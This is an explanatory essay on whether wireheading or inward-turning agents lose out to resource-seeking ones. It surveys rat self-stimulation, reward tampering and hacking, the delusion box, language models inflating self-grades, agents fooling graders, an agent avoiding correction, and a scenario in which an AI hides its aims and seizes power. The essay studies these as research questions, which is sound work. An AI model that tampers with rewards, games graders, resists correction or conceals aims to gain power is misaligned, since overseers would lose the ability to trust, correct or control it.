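# Are inward-turning agents that satisfy goals internally outcompeted by resource-seeking ones?

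## What inward-turning agents are and why selection might remove them

An inward-turning agent satisfies its goals by changing its own signals, beliefs or simulated surroundings instead of the outside world. A resource-seeking agent acts to gain and hold energy, matter, computing power or money, whatever its final purpose. An agent here is anything that acts towards goals, such as an AI system, an animal, a person or, at a stretch, a civilization. Writers on AI safety, evolution and extraterrestrial life have wondered what happens when the two kinds of agent compete. A natural guess is that resource-seeking agents end up with nearly all the resources.

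Suppose a company trains two AI systems, each of which tries to raise a number stored in a small piece of computer memory called a reward register. One system learns to write to the register, sets the number to its maximum and stops. The other takes on paid work, buys more computers with the money and runs copies of itself on them. The first system has fully achieved its goal, but it earns nothing and lasts only as long as somebody else pays for its electricity, while the copies of the second system multiply. The question is whether the same would happen to inward-turning agents more cunning than the first system, and in more complex worlds.

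### The rats at the lever

The idea of an agent that feeds its own reward mechanism comes from experiments on rats. In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, was putting electrodes into rats' brains to study a region that controls sleep, and one electrode missed the region. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of what followed. Whenever this rat went to corner A of its box, the experimenter gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back there. By the second day Olds could lead it to almost any spot by rewarding each step in the right direction with another small shock. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and the shock available halfway down one of them. The rat learned to go to the place of the shock and stopped there every time,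 never going on to the food.

In the next experiment, a rat could stimulate itself by pressing a lever in a box. After a few minutes of learning, the first rat pressed about once every five seconds. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported rates as high as 1,920 presses an hour. Sceptics suggested that the current forced the movement, as a seizure would, but Olds showed that rats would also learn a maze to get the stimulation, much as hungry rats learn one for food.

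No rat died in the original experiments, according to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), a history of the idea by two researchers. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, repeats the version in which some rats pressed the lever until they died of hunger or thirst, but The Next Web's history traces the apparent evidence of self-starvation to a 1971 study. When the experimenter cut the current, Olds's first lever-pressing rat tried about seven more times and went to sleep. Later neuroscientists have suggested that the shocks produced craving without any pleasure. Whether or not the rats felt pleasure, the experiments are relevant here because a signal that normally steers an animal towards food steered it towards a lever.

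The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in 1969. Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward mechanism directly, so that reward no longer tracks what evolution or a designer set it up to track.

### Reward, goal and fitness

Reward is a signal that shapes what an agent learns or chooses. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems, it is a number that the system learns to increase. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task its designers had in mind. In their running example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but two tiles on the grid set how much a rock and a diamond are worth. An agent that maximizes observed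 reward will step on the tiles until both are worth +1 and then collect both.

A goal is what an agent acts to bring about. It may be the reward itself or some state of the world, such as the safety of one's children. An agent whose goal is a state of the world can have reason to turn down a large reward, as when a parent refuses heroin for their children's sake.

Fitness is the rate at which a type of agent persists and spreads through copying, and it does not require rewards or goals. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) describes strands of RNA, which have neither, copying themselves in a test tube. When a chemical slowed copying, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0, so the mutant was fitter.

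Most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a propensity to leave offspring rather than a simple count of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* explains, so a fit organism may leave no descendants through bad luck. The average number of offspring can also mislead. If one type leaves two offspring per individual every year and another alternates between one and three, both average two, but after two years the first has multiplied by four and the second by three.

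In animals, evolution has made reward a rough stand-in for fitness. Tomasik (2014) points out that animals evolved to respond to concrete things, like sweetness or affection, that used to go along with spreading their genes, rather than to calculate how to spread them. On this account, a drug addict gets plenty of reward while neglecting the food, sex and power that the reward system evolved to secure.

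### Tampering, hacking, simulation and withdrawal

Reward tampering, the technical name for wireheading in AI, is an AI system's interference with the process that computes or delivers its reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between altering the reward function, which is the program that turns information into a number, and falsifying the information that program receives. The system that overwrites its register is an example of the first kind. An example of the second is a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived, and then stops driving.

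Reward hacking is the wider class and means scoring well through any loophole in the task or its grading. In 2016, an AI system playing a boat-racing game earned points for picking up items along the course, and it learned to skid in endless circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. This was reward hacking but not tampering, because the game counted the items correctly and the designers had chosen the wrong thing to count. The Next Web, however, calls it wireheading.

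Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, make the same distinction and built a real counterpart of the overwritten register. They trained two small language models on three tasks, and in one setup each model's reward was the grade it gave its own answer. On summarization, one model's reward climbed to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under an outside grader. The other model inflated its grades on arithmetic too, yet still got about three quarters of the sums right, so a model that tampers with its reward can still do much of the task. Larger systems do related things without being given control of their grades. According to Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, AI agents in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling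 or tampering with the system that graded them.

Self-simulation means living in an artificial environment that one controls. It can be a form of tampering. Everitt and colleagues put the GPS bug in the same category as the "delusion box", a device that gives an agent control of everything its reward function receives. But an agent that simply wants to explore simulated worlds, and knows they are simulated, isn't deceiving anyone or falsifying anything.

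Withdrawal means ceasing to expand or to interact with the outside world, whatever the motive. A civilization might withdraw into private pleasures, as the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined in 1964, or out of caution. Conversely, an AI system can tamper with its reward and remain very active, like the agent on the grid that first changes the value of rocks and then goes to fetch them.

### Three cases, and the difference between wanting and doing

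In a classic thought experiment, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974, *The Experience Machine*) imagines a machine that gives a person any experiences they choose from a large library. The person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and believes that everything is real. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in, and took this as a sign that people want to do things and be a certain way, as well as to have the experience of it. Surveys support his expectation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites one in which 84% of participants were against plugging in, and another, with a shorter version of the story, in which 71% were.

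Someone who plugs into Nozick's experience machine because only experience matters to them is an inward-turning agent, and self-simulation is the means. Nozick tells the reader to "ignore problems such as who will service the machines if everyone plugs in," and in a later version friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. This is fair in an inquiry into what makes a life good, but it removes the need to secure the machines and their upkeep, which is what agents would compete over. In the first survey, about a third of those who refused had rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Philosophers count that as a failure of imagination, though an evolutionary biologist might find the worry sensible.

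A person absorbed in video games is a milder case. This person spends some hours a day pursuing goals by changing a simulated world, but also works a job that pays for the console and the electricity. Turning inward is therefore a matter of degree, best measured by how much of an agent's effort and resources goes inward rather than outward.

An agent can be both inward-turning and resource-seeking, because the first term concerns where it satisfies its goals and the second concerns what it gathers and keeps. For example, a civilization whose members spend their lives in simulations might also keep a fleet to guard its power supply. It would be inward-turning because it satisfies its goals in simulations, and resource-seeking because it acts to hold energy.

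An inward goal is different from inward behaviour. An agent has an inward goal if it wants something internal, such as a high number in its own register or a pleasant simulation. It behaves inwardly if it attends to its own signals and leaves the outside world alone. AISafety.info notes that an AI system that had set its reward to the maximum might stop doing anything, or might act to make sure that nobody could undo the change. The same inward goal could therefore lead to inward or outward behaviour. An agent with an outward goal can also behave inwardly. For example, a car trying to reach a destination will sit still in the wrong street if its faulty GPS receiver indicates that it has arrived. Competition affects goals only through the behaviour they produce.

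### What selection requires

Selection is a change in the shares of different types that occurs because some persist or are copied more than others and pass on their traits. Lewontin stated three conditions for it that biologists and philosophers still use. Individuals must differ (variation), their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and parents' contributions to later generations must correlate with those of their offspring (inheritance). Inheritance can work through any mechanism, including culture. Selection does not require scarcity. It still occurs between two strains of bacteria that have more broth than they can use if one divides faster.

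Selection can act on AI systems as well as living things. Lo and Zhao observe that lines of AI models reproduce through deployment and distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an older one), vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a similar list, in which AI systems inherit traits by being adapted from earlier versions and by learning from one another. AI systems can also pass on what they learn while in use, which a companion paper by Lo and Zhao, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), models as Lamarckian evolution. A newly discovered way to reach the reward register could in principle spread down a lineage this way.

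Selection might also act on a lone civilization, or a single AI system that never copies itself, even though it has no offspring and no rivals of its own kind. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that persistence can take the place of reproduction if a system's features vary, some of its states last longer than others, and each new state is about as lasting as the ones just before it. Variations that make the system less stable are soon replaced, until one arises that makes it more stable and persists.

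Arthur uses a lock with 23 lettered wheels to show how much keeping partial successes speeds up a search. At one guess a second, guessing whole combinations would take about 10<sup>25</sup> years, while fixing each wheel once it is right takes about ten minutes. For a solitary agent, the "share" of a type becomes the share of time the agent spends as that type, and the question is which state an observer would most probably find it in.

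### The argument in five premises

Tomasik gives the core of the argument in passing and credits it to philosopher Nick Bostrom. Junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control satisfy human wants without adding to human survival or power. The values behind them would handicap humans against a hypothetical competitor species that lacked those values. The full argument, which follows, also covers AI systems and civilizations.

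1. Some capable agents would satisfy their goals internally.
2. Those agents gain and defend fewer resources than other agents do.
3. Resources decide which agents persist and leave copies.
4. Agents pass this difference on to their copies or successors, and some lineages do not turn inward.
5. Nothing stops the competition.

Therefore the share of inward-turning agents falls towards zero.

Premises 1 and 4 together provide variation, meaning agents of both kinds. If every lineage turned inward, no other type would be left to replace them. Premises 2 and 3 provide the difference in fitness, and premise 4 also provides inheritance. Premise 5 keeps selection going long enough to have an effect, and rules out, for example, a world government that protects outcompeted agents.

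The step from premise 1, which is about goals, to premise 2, which is about behaviour, relies on the unstated assumption that agents that want inward things also neglect outward ones. Premise 3 goes beyond Lewontin's conditions, which require a difference in survival or reproduction but don't specify its cause.

The conclusion is about the inward-turning agents' share of the population, not their number. Suppose there are a thousand agents of each kind, and the inward-turning ones neither die nor multiply while the resource-seeking ones double every year. After ten years, all thousand inward-turning agents still exist and are as satisfied as ever, but they make up less than 0.1% of the population.

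## Which agents would satisfy their goals internally

Premise 1 is that some capable agents would satisfy their goals internally. Olds's rats did something similar when they pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, but they didn't understand what the lever did. An AI system that understood its own reward mechanism might behave differently, depending largely on whether its goal concerns the signals it receives or the world it believes causes them.

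### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* what an ideally intelligent agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and discards each program that the observations contradict. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number assigned to each possible history. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful in theory because it finds the best strategy for whatever it maximizes, so its choices can't result from a lack of skill.

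Ring and Orseau placed a delusion box between the agent and the world. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever comes back from the world, and the agent observes the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that turns every observation into a view of a sunny beach, or every reward into a 1. The box represents any way a real system might control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

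Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents that maximize different things. The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to replace that number with 1.

It first has to be confident enough that there is a box. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the reward it expects per step if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, because it pays 1 if the box is there. For honest work, Ring and Orseau make a generous assumption, which is that work pays the full 1 if there is no box. Honest work is then worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, or 1 − P(1 − r). The agent prefers the box once

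P > 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is about 67% sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is about 91% sure.

These figures are upper limits because the calculation treats the choice as all or nothing. An agent that can try the box once and return to work if nothing happens needs far less confidence. Suppose it has 100 steps left and earns a reward of 0.9 per step from work. It loses 0.9 if the attempt fails and gains 10 if it succeeds, so trying is worthwhile at any probability above about 8%. A high reward from work therefore delays this agent's use of the box only slightly.

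The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when it reaches its goal, and this value halves with each step of delay. It recognizes success by its observations alone, so it will fake them if faking is quicker. If three observations would satisfy it and actually reaching the goal takes ten actions, the box becomes the better choice once P exceeds 2<sup>−7</sup>, a little under 1%.

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It can use the box to show itself only zeros, which it can then predict correctly every time.

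The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many as possible of the programs that might be its world, and it learns most when its predictions are wrong. The agent itself wrote the program that controls what the box displays, so while the box covers its view, it can learn that its world contains a box, but not which of the possible worlds with a box it lives in. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this one of the four agents would avoid using the box constantly. Their argument covers a version that already knows how its world works, and they expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly.

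The reward-seeker overwrites only its reward and still sees everything else, so it can still reason about the world and act in it. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau consider this closer to what drugs do to people. None of these agents can die, so none has anything to lose by using the box. Mortality changes this result, as the next section explains.

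### Judging plans by a model of the world

Three out of four supports premise 1 less strongly than it appears to, because even the goal-seeker has a goal that refers only to what it observes. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed agents whose utility depends on their model of the world instead. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he explains the idea using his own motives. His model of the world predicts that methamphetamine would stop him valuing his health and his wife. He does not take it because he values them now.

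Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference in two formulas. Let a be an action, s the state of the world it leads to, r the reward the agent would then observe, and B the agent's beliefs about how likely each of these is. A reinforcement learning agent chooses the action that maximizes

Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r,

which is the reward it expects to observe. A "utility agent" chooses the action that maximizes

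Σ B(s | a) × u(s),

where u(s) is the value of the state itself. The observed reward does not appear in the second formula, so forging it gains the agent nothing. A sufficiently clever chess program of the first kind would make its sensors report a win, while one of the second kind would have to win on the board. Everitt and Hutter point out that the same difference settles what each would do with Nozick's experience machine. The reinforcement learning agent would plug in, and the utility agent would not.

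Tomasik thinks that whether an agent would satisfy its goals internally depends on which version of its code it uses to judge plans. Suppose an agent considers rewriting its reward code to always report the maximum. If it judges the plan by what the rewritten code will report, the plan gets the highest possible score. If it judges by its current code, the plan scores very badly, because the agent foresees a future self that reports perfect satisfaction but does nothing about the things the agent currently cares about. An agent with a model of the world would then be either too stupid to find its reward channel or clever enough to leave it alone. Tomasik holds this view tentatively, having heard of real AI systems that wireheaded themselves.

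Such an agent could still turn inward by accident. Tomasik's examples include an agent that makes a bad update to its beliefs and one that changes itself without realizing that the change would corrupt its goals. Hibbard accepts that the approach needs an accurate model of the world, but replies that agents with bad models have more urgent problems, since their mistakes may destroy them before they turn inward.

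A harder problem is that somebody has to write down u. This is easy for chess, but nobody knows how to do it for an aim like making people happy, especially when the agent represents the world as numbers inside a neural network. The agent could instead learn what is valuable from the rewards it receives, but this brings back the problem of tampering.

Everitt and Hutter describe a chess agent that is unsure whether it is supposed to win. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report +1. Once it has lost and received a reward of +1, it will be certain that losing is worth +1. That is better than the 0 from a neutral position, so it loses on purpose. Strictly speaking, it has tampered with the evidence about its goal to make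 the goal easier.

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to allow an action only if the rewards the agent expects to see match the rewards it would expect from its present beliefs about what is valuable. In the example, the agent is certain that it would see +1 after the rigged loss, but it currently gives losing only a one in three chance of being worth +1, so the rule excludes the action. Among the remaining actions, losing has an expected value of −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter also tried the rule in a toy model with 20 states. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent always went to a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the rule left the constrained agent only states with a working sensor. The proof covers a single choice, not a long series, and does not rule out accidents or tampering by somebody else.

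A simpler approach, which Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent score every imagined future with its current reward function, even if that function would have changed by then. This works in their grid of rocks and diamonds, but the agent may also resist correction. In one version, the agent starts with a faulty function that rewards rocks, and visiting a tile that represents the user would correct the function. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour doesn't touch the tiles that set the rewards, but it also avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its function will never change doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds. An agent can thus protect a mistaken goal even if it has no wish to inflate its reward. Such an agent serves its user badly, but it isn't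 inward-turning, because the rocks are outside it.

### Whether training with reward produces a desire for reward

All these arguments assume that the agent maximizes a known formula. But modern AI systems are neural networks shaped by training, and nobody writes their goals into them. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a network with reward will not, in general, produce a system that mainly wants reward.

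On Turner's account, reward is an event that changes a network. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers a reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts are about reward. Similarly, suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that recognize rubbish, pick it up and carry it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but this would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. Its decisions so far have come from computations about rubbish, and by those standards pressing the button is a bad plan. Turner thinks this is also why most people don't wirehead.

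Turner argues that training selects for caring about reward no more strongly than for caring about anything that always accompanies reward. This is his reply to the objection that training should favour systems that care about reward, because it selects for whatever earns the most of it. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours a liking for red objects as much as a liking for reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but few animals have any concept of descendants.

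The argument applies only to algorithms that adjust a network's behaviour directly in response to reward, without first learning to predict reward and then planning to obtain it. AIXI does plan for reward, and Turner agrees that it would wirehead, but doubts that any real system will come to resemble it. There are also proofs that some simpler algorithms end up maximizing reward. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table of how good every situation is and spreads the value of each reward back to the situations that lead to it. If the most rewarding thing in the world were a drug on another continent, an agent following the table would eventually go there. Turner objects that the proofs don't apply to real agents, which can't try everything and would soon kill themselves if they tried.

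Others think the exceptions matter more. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest candidate is a system that learns to predict its reward and searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Everitt and Hutter's first formula describes this kind of system.

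The order in which a system learns also matters. If the robot hit the button early in training, before it cared about rubbish, the reward would strengthen button-pressing. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee this effect. It may be too late to do the same with language models, because the text they learn from contains many descriptions of reward and of machines that pursue it. They therefore already have ideas about reward that later training with rewards can strengthen. Turner noted in the essay that this case still needed analysis.

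Humans are the best evidence on the other side, as Turner acknowledges. They learn partly from reward, and some care about it a great deal. Most people would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Turner expects intelligent systems to have similar but fairly weak desires for reward alongside stronger desires for other things. If that is right, we cannot infer that a system will turn inward just because it was trained with reward, and would need to know what else the training strengthened, and when.

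### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known statement of the opposite view began as a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who wrote on Twitter that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents it as an answer to Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI system that turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bach's version of the machine would see how much work that involves and alter itself to stop caring about paperclips. Similarly, in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, a clever enough machine first considers whether doing a task is easier than getting out of it, and one machine pretends to be stupid so that people will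 leave it in peace.

This does not hold up as a general claim about superintelligent machines, because it assumes that the machine wants its reward. A machine that wants paperclips, and judges plans by what it wants now, will see that hacking its reward function produces no paperclips. The ease of the plan is no reason to choose it, since doing nothing is also easy. The theorem also assumes that the machine prefers less effort. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker uses the delusion box because the box gives a reward of 1 and honest work gives less, and effort does not enter into the calculation. People are a counterexample as well, since many pursue a degree and a happy family even though drugs are easier for them to get.

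A defender could reply that a machine rewarded according to a counter would have no obvious reason to care what the counter was supposed to count. People who worry about paperclip maximizers usually say that it is very hard to give a machine a robust grasp of human wishes, so it would be odd if giving it a robust grasp of paperclips were easy.

This is a fair point, but it isn't enough to establish Bach's claim, because a wrong goal can still be about the outside world. A machine that ended up wanting some garbled version of paperclips, or the rocks in Everitt and colleagues' grid, would still have to go out and get them. The point supports only a weaker claim, that an agent will tend to take the easiest route that it counts as success. Sometimes that means satisfying the goal internally, but often it means cheating in the outside world, for example by exploiting a loophole in the task.

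### Experiments with single learners

Experiments can show whether real learners, which make mistakes and have limited knowledge, do what the theory predicts. Some relevant experiments began as attempts to help agents explore. If a task gives a reward only at the end, an agent may never find it, so designers often add an internal reward for something useful along the way.

One such reward is the curiosity reward, which an agent gets whenever it fails to predict what it sees. Burda and colleagues (2019) put a "noisy TV" into a curious agent's environment and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The TV drastically slowed learning, as Metoyer (2026) recounts in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, although some agents still learned to collect the task's own reward.

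This is compatible with Ring and Orseau's result, in which the knowledge-seeker was the only agent to avoid constant use of the delusion box. Every world in their theory is a program that always gives the same output for the same input, so each surprise rules out some of the possible worlds. A TV with random channels keeps producing surprises that rule out nothing, so an agent rewarded for surprise, rather than for what it learns from surprise, can get stuck watching it.

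Africa and Ting, whose self-grading language models appeared in the previous section, begin with a short proof. Suppose an agent can always take a tampering action that gives the maximum reward of 1, while no honest action gives more than some lower amount, say 0.8. Each honest step then loses at least 0.2, which the agent can never make up because no later reward exceeds 1. The best policy is therefore to tamper at every step, however much the agent values future rewards.

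Africa and Ting designed their experiment to separate the effect of this incentive from ordinary overconfidence. In one condition, the models graded their own answers but an outside grader set the reward. On summarization, their grades still exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they were overconfident even when a high grade did not increase their reward. When the grade itself became the reward, the gap grew to about 0.92. On judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, where right and wrong are clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward, and roughly zero or below when an outside grader set the reward. Africa and Ting suspect that vague tasks make tampering more attractive because honest success is less certain.

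The result fits Turner's account as well as it fits the proof. Over 500 rounds of training, the reward reinforced writing high grades, and the models wrote high grades. They need not have wanted the reward or known that it existed. To explain the model that still got most of its sums right, Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat tampering and the task as two sources of reward that add up. But correct sums earned nothing when the grade set the reward. The model may have kept an ability that the training did nothing to remove.

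An agent can keep collecting reward from the self-graded reward or the noisy TV indefinitely. Eating, by contrast, stops being rewarding when an animal is full. Some researchers have therefore proposed capped rewards as a safer choice, because an agent can gain only so much by exploiting them. Metoyer tested this in November 2026 with DoorKey, a task in which the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Reaching the goal quickly earns a reward of nearly 1.

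Metoyer also gave the agent three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little with every step and falls when the matching event occurs. The agent's "drive" is the sum of the squares of its needs. Its internal reward at each step is the amount by which the drive has fallen, so the reward is negative if the drive has risen.

The starting drive is 3 × 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or 0.75, and this is also the most relief an agent can collect in one attempt at the task. If the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.30, back up to 0.40 and then down to zero, the rewards are 0.45, −0.10 and 0.40, which add up to 0.75. These rewards always add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, and the drive can't go below zero.

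In half of the runs in the main comparison, the agent also had an action that reset all its needs to zero. Only 2 of the 80 training runs with this action solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, in which the agent had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, none of the 20 runs with the action succeeded, while all 20 without it did.

An ideal agent would not have had this trouble. An agent that never reaches the goal can get at most 0.75 in total, with or without the button. Metoyer calculated what an agent could get by solving the task on 200 layouts of the grid, and the best routes with the button were worth at least 1.46 on every layout. On these routes, the agent presses the button at the start, which gives it the full 0.75 at once, and then heads for the goal. If its needs grow fast, it presses again just before it arrives, to get the relief for what has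 built up on the way. Any further presses would only delay reaching the goal. The best policy therefore tampers once or twice and still solves the task. The tampering adds little, less than 0.05 to the total in a simplified version of the grid.

The trained agents got about 0.7, less than half of what they could have had. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. They were not much like Olds's rats, though, because their actions stayed close to random. Depending on the settings, they pressed the button on between 6% and 27% of steps, compared with the 14% expected by chance. Metoyer concludes that the agents failed to learn the task, rather than that they learned to tamper.

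The reason they failed is uncertain. Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that an agent acting at random presses the button about once every seven steps, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75 without learning anything. On this account, the reward for reaching the goal is rare and gets lost among the frequent small rewards for pressing. The training records are consistent with this. In 79 of the 80 runs the agent reached the goal at least once, usually early, but very few of the runs that failed had even partly learned the task beforehand.

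Penalizing button presses solved the problem in the setting where Metoyer tried it. With no penalty, 1 of 20 runs solved the task. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 did, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 would succeed at 0.1. In the simplified grid, the best policy reaches the goal whatever the penalty, even if it is zero, so the learner needed the penalty only to discover that the task was worth doing.

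The satisfaction signal was useful as long as the agents couldn't tamper with it. In the same setting, all 20 runs with the signal and no button solved the task, compared with 11 of 20 with the task's reward alone. Metoyer used one learning algorithm on two small tasks, with nearly the same settings throughout, and didn't vary the setting that controls how strongly training encourages random behaviour. The failed agents behaved almost at random, so a different value might have changed the outcome.

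### Designs that turn inward and designs that resist

Premise 1 requires only that some capable agents turn inward, which is plausible. The most likely to do so are systems that predict the reward they will observe and plan to maximize it, followed closely by systems that judge success only by what their sensors show. Greater intelligence makes both kinds more likely to turn inward, because a better planner is more likely to find a way to control its own inputs.

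Metoyer's agents are prone to turning inward for a different reason. They settled for easy internal relief although the task would have given them more reward, and a better learner on the same grid should use the relief and do the task as well. Among agents of this type, greater capability ought to make turning inward rarer. Small learners that get stuck are therefore weak evidence of what a very capable system would do, and a capable system that plans for its reward might tamper with it even if its weaker predecessors never did.

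Agents that judge plans by their present model of the world, and value things in that world, have the best grounds for not satisfying their goals internally. They could still do so if their model is mistaken or if they can choose the evidence from which they learn their values. A system that only wants to explore simulated worlds would also pass Tomasik's test, since it could understand what it was choosing and approve. Judging plans by present values protects an agent from losing its goal, but doesn't stop it from turning inward if that was its goal from the start.

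Language models trained with reinforcement learning are harder to classify. Nobody chose a formula for them to maximize, and they know about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Giving them control of their grades is clearly unwise, and taking that control away removes the immediate incentive to inflate the grades. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it might still inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it. Such a model would be tampering with a measurement to achieve something in the outside world.

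## Why an agent with an inward goal may still seek resources

Premise 2, that inward-turning agents gain and defend fewer resources than other agents do, is true of a system that sets its reward register to the maximum and stops. But an agent that wants a high reward tomorrow as well as today has a reason to keep itself running, which may take electricity, spare parts and some protection against people who could switch it off. Whether an inward-turning agent neglects resources depends mostly on how far ahead it looks and whether it can ever have enough reward.

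### A reward-seeker that can die

Ring and Orseau's agents used the delusion box freely because nothing could harm them. In the second half of the paper, the agent's code is part of the world, which can read and rewrite it. The agent can rewrite it too, because at each step it now chooses the code it would like to run next, along with a program for the box and an ordinary action. In this setting, an agent dies when other code replaces its own.

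Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker with a "survival agent", which scores 1 at each step where its original code is still in place and 0 otherwise. They argue that, under certain conditions, the same strategy is best for both agents.

Suppose that only two programs can ever run: the original reward-seeker and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box show a reward of 0. While the original code runs, it makes the box show 1, since any lower number would be a mistake. The reward is therefore 1 at exactly the steps when the original code is in place, which are also the steps when the survival agent scores 1. Because both agents also look equally far ahead, they agree on the score of every possible future and choose the same plan.

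This reward-seeker has turned inward about as far as an agent can, since nothing outside it could raise its reward further. It will still act on the outside world whenever doing so protects its code.

The limit to two programs matters because a third could keep the box at 1 and do nothing else. The reward would stay at 1 even after this program replaced the original code, so in a world without dangers the reward-seeker could make the switch and lose nothing. The argument also assumes that the agent can overwrite its reward and still see everything else, including the reward it would otherwise have received. It also concerns an agent that already knows how its world works. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn to end up behaving in the same way, and they think that real reward-seekers could resemble survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", but they do not prove either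 claim.

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have a harder choice, because the box keeps them from seeing their surroundings. The prediction-seeker needs information to stay alive, but new information brings prediction errors, so the agent may find the box appealing despite the danger. The goal-seeker might look for a safe place before using the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

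Wanting to survive doesn't always lead an agent to expand, because hiding may take very few resources, though eliminating threats may take a great many. It can even make an agent timid. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, the world deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a particular action, then restores it. Once the survival agent thinks it is likely enough to be in such a world, it never tries that action again, so it would not find out if the danger passed.

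### Tampering that lasts

An agent that needs to survive may also seek resources because others might interfere with it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system that learns from rewards to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. An adult grizzly can take the fish out of the trainer's hands, and then it has no reason to do tricks. The AI system's reward is a number in a computer's memory. If the system wants as much reward as possible for the rest of time, its best plan is to take control of that number and keep it at the maximum.

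If an agent tampered with its reward, its operators might notice and switch it off. The agent would therefore want to prevent a shutdown, and it would also want a lasting supply of electricity and replacement parts, which could mean controlling much of the economy. Tampering before it could do all that would reveal its intentions, so Bengio and colleagues conclude that it would hide them and gain power first. On this account, the prospect of tampering can make an agent seek resources long before it touches its reward. Until then, an observer could not tell it from an agent that wanted the resources for something else.

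Bengio and colleagues call their takeover scenario speculative. The scenario also requires a system that wants reward, and Turner's argument that training doesn't usually produce such a system applies here as much as it did to premise 1.

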